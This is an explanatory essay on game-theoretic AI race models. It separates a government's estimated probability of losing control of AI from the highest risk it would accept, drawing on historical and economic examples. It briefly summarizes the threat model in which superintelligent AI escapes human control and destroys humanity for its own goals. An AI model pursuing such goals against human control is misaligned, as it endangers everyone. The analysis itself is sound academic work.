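# Differing probability estimates and differing risk attitudes in AI race models

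## The decision to race and the two quantities behind it

An AI race model is a simplified mathematical account of rival governments deciding whether to develop advanced artificial intelligence (AI) at full speed or to slow or stop its development. Game theorists and scholars of international relations use these models to work out when states will race or hold back, and what could change their choice. The choice is hard because the technology might escape human control and ruin everyone, including the state that built it. A government's decision depends on two quantities: the probability it assigns to that disaster and the highest probability at which it would still race.

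### The race and the danger both sides share

Most writing on AI races focuses on the United States and China. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) describes a narrative in the United States that a race is already under way. It cites the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress and in 2024 recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire artificial general intelligence (AGI). AGI is AI that performs most cognitive tasks at least as well as the most competent humans. Getting it first is attractive because it could quickly lead to superintelligence, which would far exceed human ability, and some people believe that the first country to have superintelligence could dominate the rest.

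Past arms races already carried the risk that a rival would pull ahead or that the competition would end in war. Rendall and colleagues argue that the AI race adds a new risk, that humanity could lose control of the technology it is competing to build. Loss of control means that advanced AI escapes effective human direction, with catastrophic results for all sides. In *Which Future?*, Nielsen (2026) summarizes the usual argument that a superintelligent system becomes extremely powerful and destroys humanity, without malice, because doing so is convenient for its goals, much as people have wiped out other species. Nielsen finds this plausible and reports that well-informed people disagree intensely about it, so two governments that consult good experts could arrive at very different estimates of its probability.

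*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) treats loss of control as a "public cost", one that falls on the developer and the rival alike. The owner of an ordinary weapon can aim it and hope to avoid the harm, but a system that no human directs could harm the country that built it as readily as any other, and nobody would escape human extinction. A state that races is therefore gambling with its own survival, so even a wholly selfish government has reason to care about the danger. A state that holds back can still be ruined by one that races.

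Rushing increases the risk of disaster. Tests and staged releases reduce that risk but take time, so a state that fears losing the race has a reason to skip them. Roussel and colleagues describe safety as a tax on capability.

### When a state races

Turning this into a rule takes a few ideas from decision theory. A probability is a number between 0 and 1 that expresses how likely an event is. Odds express the same thing as the ratio of the chance that the event happens to the chance that it doesn't. For example, a probability of 5 percent is odds of 5 to 95, or 1 to 19, and a probability of one half is even odds. Odds are easier to update on new evidence, because updating means multiplying them by a single number.

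Utility is a number for how much a decision-maker values an outcome. The expected utility of a gamble is the sum of each possible outcome's utility multiplied by its probability. A gamble with an even chance of utility 10 or utility 0 has an expected utility of 5, so a decision-maker should prefer a certain outcome with utility 6. O'Donoghue and Somerville (2018), in *Modeling Risk Aversion in Economics*, call this the standard approach to risk in economics, but add that economists and psychologists have found various problems with it as a description of how people actually choose. The rule below has the same weakness because it assumes a government that weighs outcomes consistently, which real cabinets may not do.

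Take a state that can either race or join its rival in restraint. If it races, suppose that one of two things happens: it wins safely, or control is lost and catastrophe follows. Give catastrophe a utility of 0 and a safe win a utility of 1. Mutual restraint falls somewhere between them, at a value u. Write p for the probability that the state assigns to loss of control if it races. Then:

Expected utility of racing = (1 − p) × 1 + p × 0 = 1 − p

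Expected utility of restraint = u

The state races when 1 − p is greater than u, or equivalently when p is less than 1 − u. This cutoff, p* = 1 − u, is the state's acceptance threshold, the highest probability of loss of control at which it would still race.

Suppose u is 0.95, so that the state regards mutual restraint as almost as good as winning. Its threshold is then 5 percent, or odds of 1 to 19. If it estimates the danger at 3 percent, racing is worth 0.97 and it races. If it estimates the danger at 8 percent, racing is worth 0.92 and it prefers restraint. At exactly 5 percent it has no preference. A state that values restraint halfway between ruin and victory, with u at 0.5, would race at any risk below 50 percent.

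A state with u at 0.95 would be just willing to trade assured mutual restraint for a lottery with a 95 percent chance of a safe win and a 5 percent chance of catastrophe. The value of u therefore reflects both how the state ranks the outcomes and how willing it is to gamble on them, and so does p*.

A utility of 0 means only that catastrophe is the worst outcome on the scale, not that it is mild. An analyst could instead assign +1 to a safe win, +0.5 to restraint and −9 to catastrophe. Restraint is then 9.5 points above the bottom of a 10-point scale, so u is again 0.95. Lowering catastrophe to −99 raises u to 0.995 and reduces the threshold to half a percent. A state will therefore accept less risk the worse it judges catastrophe to be relative to the prize. Roussel and colleagues use a scale like this one, fixing a safe win at 1 and letting the disutility of uncontrolled superintelligence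 be as large as a state judges it to be.

In their model, a state that races runs a 15 percent risk of catastrophe. They base this figure on surveys of AI researchers, which they concede are very uncertain. A government acts on its own estimate of the risk, but one that shared the modellers' estimate would, under the simple rule, race only if its u were below 0.85.

The simple rule omits the possibility of a safe loss, in which the rival wins and nothing goes wrong. Roussel and colleagues allow for this outcome, but under the simple rule a state that races and avoids catastrophe always wins. The rule also assumes that the rival will hold back too. If the rival would race regardless, stopping no longer keeps the state safe, and u overstates the value of stopping.

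### An estimate and a limit

The two quantities differ in kind. The state's p is a judgement about the world, and such judgements can be wrong, even when experts make them. In 1954 the designers of an American hydrogen bomb expected the Castle Bravo test to yield 6 megatons, but it yielded 15. Nielsen explains that they had believed one of the two lithium isotopes in the bomb would stay inert. The explosion immediately showed that they were wrong. A probability of losing control of AI is harder to check, because a race can end well whether the risk was high or low. But it is still a claim about how AI systems will behave, and whether it is right depends on how they do behave.

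The threshold p* is the highest probability of catastrophe the state would accept. A critic can call a government reckless for accepting a 5 percent chance, or timid for refusing 1 percent, and no measurement of AI systems would settle the disagreement. The threshold can also rest on a mistake, since a government may overestimate the benefits of winning, but correcting that mistake would not change its estimate of the danger.

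The probability of losing control of AI is easy to confuse with the perceived cost of losing control. Roussel and colleagues argue that the perceived cost is rising, and they cite open letters and opinion polls, including a 2023 YouGov poll in which 43 percent of respondents were at least somewhat concerned about AI causing human extinction. People might be concerned because they think extinction is likely, or because they think even a small chance of it is intolerable. Since the model fixes the risk of racing at 15 percent, all of that concern has to count as cost.

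### Igniting the atmosphere

The physicists of the Manhattan Project, the American effort to build an atomic bomb during the Second World War, had to consider both quantities. At a meeting in Berkeley in 1942, Edward Teller asked whether the heat of a bomb could make nitrogen nuclei in the air fuse, releasing enough energy to spread the reaction through the whole atmosphere. Robert Oppenheimer, soon to direct the Los Alamos laboratory, was alarmed enough to take a train to see Arthur Compton, who ran the project's laboratory in Chicago.

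Hans Bethe, later the head of theory at Los Alamos, worked on the problem. In a 1991 interview with Horgan, in *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*, he recalled finding the reaction "just incredibly unlikely". For the fire to spread, fusion in each newly heated region must produce more energy than the region loses. But hot electrons radiate energy, which escapes because air is transparent to that radiation. Teller and two colleagues set out the full calculation in a 1946 report and found that the losses always exceeded the gains. Bethe (1946) publicly judged the bombs "safe by enormous margins", comparing them with stars. A bomb heats the surrounding air or water to about a million degrees, while the centre of an ordinary star is at about 20 million degrees, and even there the relevant reactions take millions of years.

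Wiescher and Langanke (2024), in *Manhattan Project astrophysics*, note that at the time of the first test, in July 1945, nobody had measured how readily the nuclei in question fuse, so physicists could not strictly rule out ignition. Bethe thought this gap was harmless because the theory only had to be extended to low energies, where it had worked well before. In the early 1950s, physicists at Oak Ridge made the measurements and found that fusion was less likely than Teller's group had assumed. These differences all concern p, which people who had done the calculations put lower than those who had not, and which new data could lower further. Bethe told Horgan that Compton kept worrying because he had never seen the calculations.

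A separate question was how small the chance had to be for the work to continue. In 1959 *The American Weekly*, a newspaper supplement, published the novelist Pearl Buck's account of a conversation with Compton. Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* reprints the paragraph in which she wrote that Compton would have stopped the project if the calculated chance of vaporising the earth had exceeded "approximately three in one million". According to Buck, the figure was "slightly less", and the project continued.

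Buck's paragraph contains both an estimate and a cutoff. The cutoff, three in a million, is a p*. On the scale above, it implies a u of 0.999997, which means that a world under Nazi rule was very nearly as good as success when compared with extinction. This fits other words that Buck attributed to Compton: "Better to accept the slavery of the Nazis" than to risk the end of mankind.

It is disputed whether Compton ever named such a figure. The radiation physicist Horace Dudley repeated it in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* in 1975, and Bethe answered that there had never been any such probability: "Ignition is not a matter of probabilities; it is simply impossible." This refutes the estimate but not the cutoff, since someone can sincerely set a limit of three in a million on an event whose true chance is zero. Two other objections cast doubt on the cutoff as well. Bethe also said that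 Buck had "completely misunderstood" Compton, and Philip Ball, in Nautilus' *The Day Oppenheimer Feared He Might Blow Up the World*, wonders how much of the interview took place, because many of her quotations repeat Compton's 1956 memoir almost word for word. Dudley's article is not independent support for the number, because he took it from Buck. Horgan misreports it as "one in three million", which is nine times smaller. The figure is still a good illustration of a threshold, but it is not reliable evidence of what Compton said.

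PC Gamer quotes the physicist Max Tegmark urging AI companies to calculate a "Compton constant", which he defines as the probability of losing control of superintelligence. This constant is an estimate of risk, p, although Compton is remembered for a cutoff, the highest risk he would accept. A company that published its Compton constant would still have to say at what probability it would stop.

In diplomacy, good evidence of the danger may persuade a government that underrates it to stop racing. A government that already believes in the danger and accepts it may keep racing despite the same evidence, so others have to change what it stands to gain by restraint or lose by racing.

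## Putting beliefs and risk attitudes into a model as separate terms

To find out why a government is racing, an analyst needs a model in which the government's estimate of the danger and its willingness to gamble can vary independently. The estimate is a probability, p. Willingness to gamble is harder to represent. It can enter a model through the value of the middle outcome, the curvature of utility over something measurable, or a weighting of probabilities. These methods can all produce the same threshold, but they predict different behaviour when the choice changes.

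### Three ways to represent caution

The simplest method represents a state's attitude to risk through u, the value of mutual restraint in the basic model. A state with a u of 0.81 will race at any risk below 19 percent, and a more cautious state has a higher u. The drawback is that u also reflects how well the state does under restraint.

The curvature method requires a good that comes in amounts, such as money or years of life. Most people value an extra dollar less the more dollars they have. Economists often describe this with a utility function called constant relative risk aversion, in which one parameter, γ (gamma), sets how quickly the value of an extra unit falls. When the amount doubles, an extra unit becomes worth half as much if γ is 1, a quarter as much if γ is 2 and an eighth as much if γ is 3. If γ is 0, every unit is worth the same. For γ below 1, and a catastrophe that leaves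 nothing, the threshold is:

p* = 1 − (amount under restraint ÷ amount after a safe win)^(1 − γ)

Suppose restraint gives a state 81 percent of what a win would give it. With γ at 0, the state accepts a risk of up to 19 percent. With γ at 0.5, the exponent is one half, so restraint gives the square root of 0.81, or 0.9, of the utility of a win, and the state accepts a risk of only up to 10 percent. The limit falls because the last 19 percent of the prize now adds less utility.

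Buchak, in *Risk and Tradeoffs*, argues that curvature misses a different reason for caution. She imagines Alice and Bob, who both prefer a certain $50 to a coin toss for $100 or nothing. Alice needs exactly $50 for a bus ticket and has little use for more. Bob would enjoy the second $50 as much as the first, but he wants to be sure of getting something. Expected utility theory has to give both of them a curved utility function. Buchak instead gives Bob a straight one and adds a risk function, r, which converts the probability of getting the better outcome into a weight:

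Value of a gamble = worse outcome + r(probability of the better outcome) × (better outcome − worse outcome)

One possible risk function squares the probability. A probability of one half then gets a weight of one quarter, so the coin toss is worth $25 to Bob. A state that races wins safely with probability 1 − p, so racing is worth (1 − p)² under this risk function. The state races when (1 − p)² exceeds u, which is the same as p being below 1 − √u. If u is 0.81, it races when p is below 10 percent, whereas an expected-utility state with the same u races when p is below 19 percent.

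Buchak holds that the risk function is neither a belief nor a desire. If the state thinks that racing carries an 8 percent risk, its risk function gives success a weight of 0.92², or about 0.85. An analyst inferring the state's beliefs from its behaviour who mistook this weight for a probability would conclude that the state put the danger at 15 percent, almost twice its real estimate.

The main evidence for something like Buchak's theory comes from choices that expected utility cannot explain. In a puzzle devised by the economist Maurice Allais, most people prefer a 10 percent chance of $5 million to an 11 percent chance of $1 million. But most also prefer a certain $1 million to a gamble with an 89 percent chance of $1 million, a 10 percent chance of $5 million and a 1 percent chance of nothing. No assignment of utilities to the three sums produces both preferences, but a risk function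 that gives extra weight to certainty can. These are individuals choosing between sums of money, though, and a cabinet deciding about national survival might choose differently.

### Why "risk-averse" needs a scale

International relations scholars often call leaders risk-averse or risk-acceptant. O'Neill (1998), in *Risk Aversion in International Relations Theory*, gives the example of a risk-acceptant Khrushchev and a risk-averse Brezhnev, and argues that most such labels are formally meaningless. Calling someone risk-averse compares them with a neutral standard. In economics, a risk-neutral person is indifferent between a gamble and its average payout, for example between an even chance of $200 or nothing and a certain $100. Anyone who prefers the certain $100 is risk-averse.

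This standard compares a gamble with its average outcome, so it requires an interval scale, on which equal differences mean equal amounts. Money has such a scale, since the difference between $2 and $3 is the same as the difference between $5 and $6. Unemployment rates and numbers of deaths do too. But a government deciding whether to sign a treaty or enter a war is usually pursuing several goals at once, and victory and defeat have no average to compare the gamble with.

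Even when a goal is measurable, a person can be risk-acceptant on one measure of it and risk-averse on another. O'Neill imagines someone who invests $10,000 for ten years and whose utility is the annual interest rate raised to the power 3/2. If the rate is equally likely to be 6 or 14 percent, this investor prefers the gamble to a certain 10 percent, the average rate, and so is risk-acceptant about interest rates. In dollars, the investment grows to about $17,900 at 6 percent and about $37,100 at 14 percent, for an average of $27,500. The investor prefers a certain $27,500 to the gamble, and so is risk-averse about money.

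The investor values the gamble the same as a guaranteed return of 10.4 percent, or about $26,900. That is more than the $25,900 from a guaranteed 10 percent, but less than the gamble's average payout. This is not a contradiction, because only the scale changed and the investor's preferences stayed the same. One could object that the investor really wants money. O'Neill replies that money is for spending, in this case on a vacation, and that counting vacation days could reverse the label again.

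Some scholars have tried to construct the missing scale by spacing outcomes equally. In his original theory of war, Bueno de Mesquita placed defeat, peace and victory at equal intervals and classed a leader as risk-averse if the utility of peace was above the midpoint. In the AI race, this rule would class any state with u above 0.5 as risk-averse, including one that would accept a 45 percent chance of ruin. O'Neill objects that the spacing is arbitrary. Splitting defeat into "losing badly", "losing" and "losing indecisively" changes the positions of the outcomes and can reverse the label without any change in the leader.

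O'Neill also criticizes scholars who treat a risky choice as proof that a leader likes risk. A risk-averse leader will also take a gamble if its expected utility is higher than that of the safer option. He suspects that hindsight makes this mistake worse, because scholars tend to cite decisions that failed. They might analyse Kennedy's invasion at the Bay of Pigs as risk-acceptant, but not his blockade of Cuba during the missile crisis.

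He fixes this by comparing decision-makers with each other. An analyst matches each outcome for state A with the corresponding outcome for state B, then plots B's utilities against A's. If the points form a curve that bulges upward, B is more risk-averse than A. The matched outcomes don't have to be possible at the same time, so the analyst can pair an American victory with a Chinese one.

In the three-outcome model, both states assign a utility of 0 to catastrophe and 1 to a safe win, so the comparison depends entirely on the utility they assign to restraint. If A assigns it 0.81 and B assigns it 0.95, the curve that maps A's utilities to B's bulges upward, which makes B more risk-averse. B also has the lower threshold p*, at 5 percent compared with A's 19 percent. With three outcomes, "more risk-averse" therefore has a definite meaning, but it means only "has a lower p*".

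With a fourth outcome, it may be impossible to say which state is more risk-averse. Suppose A values a safe loss at 0.5 and restraint at 0.8, while B values them at 0.2 and 0.9. B is keener on restraint but also more afraid of losing to its rival. The curve of B's utilities plotted against A's is convex and then concave, so O'Neill's definition does not rank the two states. An analyst could still compare their thresholds in a particular choice, but should not call either more risk-averse in general.

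### When to separate stakes from risk attitude

O'Neill's definition does not explain why one state has a lower threshold than another. The state with the lower threshold may dislike gambling, or it may do well under restraint and have little to gain from winning. The second explanation concerns its stakes, meaning how it ranks the outcomes and how far apart it places them. In the three-outcome model, both explanations raise u, which is the only feature of the state's preferences that affects its choice between racing and restraint. Someone who only needs to predict that choice, with the outcomes unchanged, can leave risk attitude and stakes combined and work with p and p*.

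The distinction matters when the outcomes change or the state faces a different gamble. Three states can have the same threshold of 10 percent for different reasons. State X gets 90 percent of the prize under restraint and is risk-neutral. States Y and Z get 81 percent under restraint. Y has curved utility, with γ at 0.5, while Z values the prize in proportion to its size but squares probabilities, as in Buchak's example.

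| State | Source of its caution | Threshold now | Threshold if restraint gives 5 points more of the prize | Threshold if the program may fizzle out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | Good position under restraint | 10% | 5% | 10% |
| Y | Curved utility | 10% | 7.3% | 10% |
| Z | Weighting of probabilities | 10% | 7.3% | 5.3% |

Making restraint more attractive halves X's threshold but has a smaller effect on Y's and Z's. The last column separates Y from Z by giving the AI program an even chance of fizzling out and leaving the state where restraint would have left it. The threshold there is the highest risk of ruin the state would accept, given that the program does not fizzle. The chance of a fizzle doesn't change X's or Y's threshold, because a fizzle leads to the same result as restraint. Z becomes more cautious because it would be giving up the certainty of avoiding ruin, which it values highly,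 for a less than even chance of winning, which it discounts heavily.

An analyst must therefore separate stakes from risk attitude to predict how a state would respond to a better offer, or to use its behaviour in one gamble to predict its behaviour in another. The second kind of prediction can easily be wrong. O'Neill cites research in psychology and management in which people showed fairly stable attitudes within a type of risk, but behaved differently depending on whether the danger was physical, emotional or monetary. If governments are similar, a state's caution in trade disputes is weak evidence of how cautious it would be about AI.

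### A race model with a fixed risk

Published models differ in which of these quantities they vary. The earliest, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), is now mainly of historical interest. As Roussel and colleagues describe it, competitors choose how much to invest in safety, and competitive pressure and knowledge of a rival's progress lead them to invest too little. The danger results from their choices, and they don't disagree about how large it is. The cost of catastrophe cannot exceed the value of winning in the model.

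Roussel and colleagues remove that limit on the cost. In their model, two states each choose to race or pause. A safe win is worth 1 and catastrophe is worth −C. A safe loss is worth 1 − W, where W is the winner's advantage, so the loser gets nothing in a winner-takes-all race (W = 1). There is no catastrophe if the winner paused, but a winner that raced avoids catastrophe with probability s, which they set at 0.85. Racing improves a state's chance of winning.

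They then calculate how large C must be for a state to pause. If its rival is pausing, the condition is:

C ≥ [W ÷ (1 − s)] × (1 − e^(−B)) × L − 1

Here L is the state's chance of losing when both make the same choice, and e is the constant, about 2.718. B measures the speed gained by racing and equals (1 − s) / σ, where σ is the uncertainty about whether and how anyone can build superintelligence. For evenly matched states in a winner-takes-all race with σ at 0.1, the state pauses if C is at least 1.6, or at least 8.9 if the rival is racing. Depending on where the two states fall relative to such cutoffs, both pause, both race, only the leader pauses, or either a joint pause or a joint race can be stable.

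Rearranging the condition shows how probability and cost combine:

(1 − s) × (1 + C) ≥ W × (1 − e^(−B)) × L

The left side is the risk of catastrophe multiplied by the difference in value between a safe win and catastrophe, 1 + C. The right side reflects the competitive gain from racing, about 0.39 in the example. If that gain stays fixed, doubling the risk has the same effect as doubling 1 + C. A state that estimates the risk at 15 percent pauses when C reaches 1.6, and one that estimates it at 30 percent pauses when C reaches 0.3. The acceptance threshold is 0.39 ÷ (1 + C), so a state whose C is 9 would race only if it estimated the risk at below 3.9 percent.

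To introduce beliefs, a modeller would have to split s into two variables, because in the published equations s determines both the risk and the speed gained by cutting corners. A government can change its estimate of the danger without its laboratories getting any faster. When the rival is racing, that estimate also affects how the government values losing, because the rival's victory might not be safe either.

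Like the YouGov poll, the other evidence Roussel and colleagues give for a rising perceived cost could equally reflect a higher estimate of the probability. They cite a 2023 open letter with over 30,000 signatories calling for a six-month pause, a Reuters/Ipsos poll in which 61 percent of Americans believed that AI poses risks to humanity, and the declaration signed by 28 countries at the 2023 Bletchley Park summit. They also report that 64 percent of Americans oppose developing superintelligence until it is demonstrably safe and controllable. People who set that condition might accept the technology if they thought the risk was small.

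Roussel and colleagues say opinion is shifting because of advances in AI capabilities, more incidents of unpredictable behaviour and growing scientific agreement about control problems. These are reasons to think that losing control is more likely, whereas human extinction would have been just as bad a decade ago. Expert estimates also vary. In the surveys behind the 15 percent figure, between 38 and 51 percent of researchers saw at least a 10 percent chance of an extremely bad outcome, so many others put it lower. Yet when Roussel and colleagues suggest adding beliefs to a future version of the model, they mean beliefs about the cost of uncontrolled superintelligence rather than its probability.

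Their main result survives this criticism. A pause can serve a state's own interests whether the perceived cost rises or the estimated probability does.

### How far curvature moves the acceptable risk

Economists have asked how much risk of extinction humanity should accept for the benefits of AI. Their models don't include a race with a rival, but they give thresholds for acceptable risk and show what those thresholds depend on.

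In *The A.I. Dilemma*, Jones (2023) supposes that AI makes consumption grow by 10 percent a year but carries a 1 percent chance of extinction for each year of use. As people get richer, they value extra consumption less and staying alive more. Society should stop using the AI when a year of life is worth 10 times a year's consumption, a threshold equal to the growth rate divided by the annual risk. Jones puts the current American figure at 6, based on a value of about $250,000 for a year of life and consumption of about $40,000 per person.

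How soon the figure rises from 6 to 10 depends on γ, while the annual risk of extinction is the same in every case. With γ at 1 (log utility), society should run the AI for 40 years, over which consumption grows by a factor of 55 and the accumulated risk of extinction reaches 33 percent. With γ at 2, it should stop after four and a half years, with consumption up 57 percent and a total risk of 4 percent. With γ at 3, the total risk is 2 percent.

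The estimate of the danger can matter just as much. With log utility and an estimated annual risk of 1 percent, the best policy accepts a one-in-three chance of extinction. Doubling the estimate to 2 percent lowers the stopping point from 10 to 5. The current figure of 6 is already above that, so society should never start, even with log utility.

In a second model, Jones replaces the annual risk with a single risk at launch and calculates the highest risk worth taking, which is an acceptance threshold in the strict sense.

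| γ | 10% growth | 10% growth and half the death rate | Infinite consumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 57% | 93% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% |

When γ is 2 or 3, utility has an upper limit, so even infinite consumption adds little. Jones (2025) illustrates this in later slides, *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, with the line "We do not need a 4th flat screen TV". The slides give a cutoff of "2% or less" for both values of γ, while the 2023 table gives 4.9 percent for γ = 2, so anyone quoting these figures should name the version.

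In the table, γ varies by row and the prize by column. Halving the death rate raises the threshold at γ = 3 from 1.9 to 26.5 percent, because longer lives compensate directly for a risk of death. A decision-maker who accepts a 25 percent risk could therefore have log utility and hope only for growth, or have a γ of 3 and hope to live to 200.

Wealth also affects how much risk a person should accept. In Jones's formula with γ at 2, a year of life is worth 6 years of consumption for an average American but only 2.5 for someone who consumes half as much. The American should refuse to start using the AI if the annual risk is above 1.7 percent, while the poorer person could accept up to 4 percent. Both have the same γ, so the difference comes from what they stand to gain. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, use the same mechanism to argue that richer societies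 will sacrifice more for safety.

Economists call γ risk aversion, but Jones attributes his results to people having less and less use for extra consumption. Alice is cautious for the same reason. Modeling a society of people like Bob, who could enjoy unlimited consumption but want to be sure of surviving, would also require a risk function.

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) measures the prize in years of life and assumes that people alive today have an average of 40 years left. Superintelligence might keep death rates at the level of healthy 20-year-olds, which would give a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. Launching it immediately then increases life expectancy if (1 − p) × 1,400 is greater than 40, which is true for any p below 97 percent. This is the curvature formula with γ at 0. This cutoff depends heavily on the size of the prize. In one of the paper's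 tables, it falls to 33 percent if life expectancy rises only to 60 years.

Bostrom also considers people who value each additional year less than the one before. He takes values for γ of 0.15, 0.26 and 0.35 from research in health economics. In the curvature formula, a γ of 0.26 lowers the 97 percent cutoff to 93 percent, and a γ of 0.35 lowers it to 90 percent. Bostrom himself uses curvature to work out how long to delay the launch while safety research reduces the risk. If the risk starts at 50 percent and falls by a tenth each year, the optimal delay in one version of his model is 6.7 years without curvature and 8.4 years with a γ of 0.26.

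Bostrom's 0.26 and Jones's 2 are not comparable, because one describes the value of extra years and the other the value of extra consumption. Comparing them would repeat the mistake in O'Neill's interest-rate example. But one can test Bostrom's values against his own observation that few people would accept a coin toss between doubling their remaining lifespan and dying immediately. Someone with a γ of 0.26 would refuse the coin toss but accept a 40 percent chance of death to double their remaining lifespan, which also seems more than most people would accept. For someone who would accept at most a 10 percent chance, γ would be about 0.85, and the 97 percent cutoff would fall to about 42 percent.

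The formula stops working when γ reaches 1, because immediate death is then infinitely bad and no risk is acceptable. Jones avoids this by setting the utility of death separately and basing the value of life on American data.

The 97 percent figure is also open to a moral objection. In a footnote, Bostrom allows p to stand for the expected share of humanity that dies. His formula then gives the original gamble the same score as a policy that is certain to kill 97 percent of people so that the other 3 percent can live for 1,400 years. Most people would find that policy appalling, but it leaves survivors who could have descendants, while the gamble would probably leave nobody. Anyone who cares even slightly about future generations therefore has a reason to consider the gamble even worse. Jones acknowledges a similar problem in his own model, which treats the death of a tenth of the population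 as equivalent to a 10 percent chance of extinction.

Bostrom defends the figure by saying that it marks only when a launch would increase the life expectancy of people now alive. He deliberately leaves future generations out of the analysis and writes that it does not by itself support any particular policy. That is a fair answer, but it limits the figure's use to an analyst. The figure is the threshold for a decision-maker who cares only about people alive today and values every year of life equally, and governments don't have to share those values.

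### A checklist for reading a model

1. Find the probability of catastrophe and ask whose estimate it is. If every state uses the modeller's figure, the model cannot represent a disagreement about the danger.
2. Check whether the symbol for risk also affects something else, such as the speed of development.
3. Work out the threshold p*, even if the modeller never states it.
4. Where the modeller calls a state risk-averse, ask over what good, on what scale or compared with whom.
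5. When the threshold changes between two versions of the model, see whether the modeller changed the curvature, the weighting of probabilities or the prize.
6. Take the evidence that the modeller offers for a change in cost or risk attitude, and ask whether a change in the estimated probability would explain it equally well.

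## Why a choice to race does not reveal its reason

Governments do not usually publish their estimate of the danger, let alone the highest risk they would accept. An analyst has to infer both from behaviour, and the most visible behaviour is the decision to race. But states with very different estimates and risk limits can make that decision, and the range of such states widens further when the model includes a rival that may race too.

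### Two states that race

From here on, State A is a government that puts the probability of losing control at 2 percent and would accept up to 5 percent. State B puts it at 20 percent and would accept up to 50 percent. Under the simple rule both race, because each state's estimate, p, is below the highest probability it would accept, p*. A races because it thinks the danger is small, while B thinks the danger is large but is willing to accept it. This is an example of observational equivalence, in which different explanations predict the same observed behaviour.

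Each possible state can be plotted as a point on a square chart, with its estimate p on the horizontal axis and its threshold p* on the vertical axis, both running from 0 to 100 percent. The states that race are those above the diagonal, where p* is greater than p. They fill a triangle that covers half the square. A is near the bottom left corner and B is further up, but the triangle also contains a state that estimates 0.1 percent and accepts 1 percent, and one that estimates 60 percent and accepts 90 percent. Knowing that a state races therefore doesn't reveal where in the triangle it is.

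If an analyst knows either a government's estimate of the danger or the highest risk it will accept, the decision to race sets only an upper or lower limit on the other. If leaked documents show that a government puts the danger at 20 percent, its decision to race means that it accepts more than 20 percent, but its threshold could be 21 percent or 90. If the analyst instead knows that the threshold is 5 percent, the estimate must be lower than that, but it could be 4 percent or zero.

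Watching for longer doesn't reveal the reason either. If neither the estimates nor the thresholds change, A and B will both keep racing, and an analyst who gave the two explanations even odds at the start should still give them even odds ten years later. The difference would appear only if something changed. For example, if both governments came to believe that the danger was 10 percent, A would stop and B would carry on.

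### A calibration that fits two different dangers

Economists face the same problem when they fit a model to behaviour. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models a race between three AI labs, from the point at which AI can automate machine-learning engineering to the point at which it surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab decides how much of its computing power to devote to making its models more capable. Devoting more helps the lab reach the end point sooner and improves its odds of commercial leadership, but also raises the risk of a catastrophe that would ruin all three labs.

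Gan assumes that racing labs spend half their computing power on this research, and then works out how strongly the contest must reward speed for that to be each lab's best choice. The labs settle at a level of spending where:

Danger removed by one more month of delay = N × r + κ × (N − 1) × π

N is the number of labs, and r is the monthly discount rate, which measures their impatience. π is the prize for leadership as a share of everything the labs stand to gain, and κ (kappa) measures how much a head start improves a lab's odds of winning that prize. Impatience has three times the weight because each lab bears only a third of the danger its own speed creates.

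In the main version, racing carries a 75 percent probability of catastrophe. Gan takes this figure from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. At that probability, a month of delay removes 8.3 points of cumulative hazard, the sum of the monthly risks. Impatience accounts for only 0.75 of those points, so the contest between labs must account for the other 7.5. That requires a κ of 0.075, which means that a one-year head start multiplies a lab's odds against a rival by 2.5.

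Gan then repeats the exercise with a 25 percent probability of catastrophe. A month of delay now removes only 1.7 points, so the contest has to supply about 1 point. By the same formula, a year's head start would multiply a lab's odds by only about 1.1. In both versions, the labs devote exactly half their computing power to research. Someone who saw only that split could not tell whether the danger was severe and the contest fierce, or both were milder.

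Even with the danger fixed at 75 percent, the labs' spending determines only the product of κ and π. Gan sets the prize, π, at half of what the labs stand to gain. If π were a quarter, κ would have to be twice as large, and a year's head start would multiply the odds by 6. If π were three quarters, the head start would multiply them by 1.8.

The choice between these versions affects what would slow the labs down. Gan compares racing with a common rule that sets the same research share for every lab. At 75 percent, removing the contest closes 91 percent of the gap in catastrophe probability between racing and the common rule, and the labs cut their research to a third of one percent of their computing power. At 25 percent, removing the contest closes 69 percent of the gap, and research falls only to 5.2 percent. If each lab first has to bear all the danger it creates, removing the contest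 closes less of the gap in both versions, but the two versions still differ.

The labs' behaviour does rule out some estimates. If the probability of catastrophe at full speed is below about 11.8 percent, no value of κ fits, because impatience alone would push the labs past the halfway mark even without a contest. A lab that could put 95 percent of its computing power into research but stops at 50 must have some reason to hold back. A state's choice to race puts an upper bound on its estimate, equal to its threshold, whereas a choice of speed can also give a lower bound.

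This floor depends on the model's other assumptions. Gan's discount rate is 0.25 percent a month, and at 0.1 percent the floor would drop to about 5 percent. Gan also finds that no κ fits if the race at full speed lasts less than about 13 months, even with the danger at 75 percent, so if no κ fits, the modeller might have the length of the race wrong. Surveys of AI researchers give median estimates of 5 to 10 percent. These look too low to fit, but they are not estimates of the danger in a race at full speed, which Gan expects to be higher.

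Gan's result applies to governments only by analogy, since the players are labs and the half share is an assumption about them rather than a measurement. The refitted term is the reward for being early, which is a payoff rather than a risk attitude. All three labs face the same hazard and maximize their expected gains. If a modeller also let the labs' willingness to gamble vary, there would be one more unknown to fit to the same single observation.

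### When the rival may race too

So far the rival has held back. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma*, a 2026 forum post by a philosophy teacher, has a simple model in which the rival also chooses whether to race. Winning the race safely is worth W, losing it to a rival whose AI is safe is worth −W, and catastrophe is worth −D. If neither side builds the technology, both get 0. If both race, each has an even chance of finishing first. Whoever finishes first loses control of its AI with probability p, and only the winner's AI matters.

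| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| State races | (1 − p)W − pD | −pD |
| State holds back | 0 | −(1 − p)W − pD |

When both race, the even chances of winning and losing cancel out, which leaves only the risk of catastrophe.

If the rival holds back, racing is better when (1 − p)W is greater than pD. Rearranging gives:

p < W ÷ (W + D)

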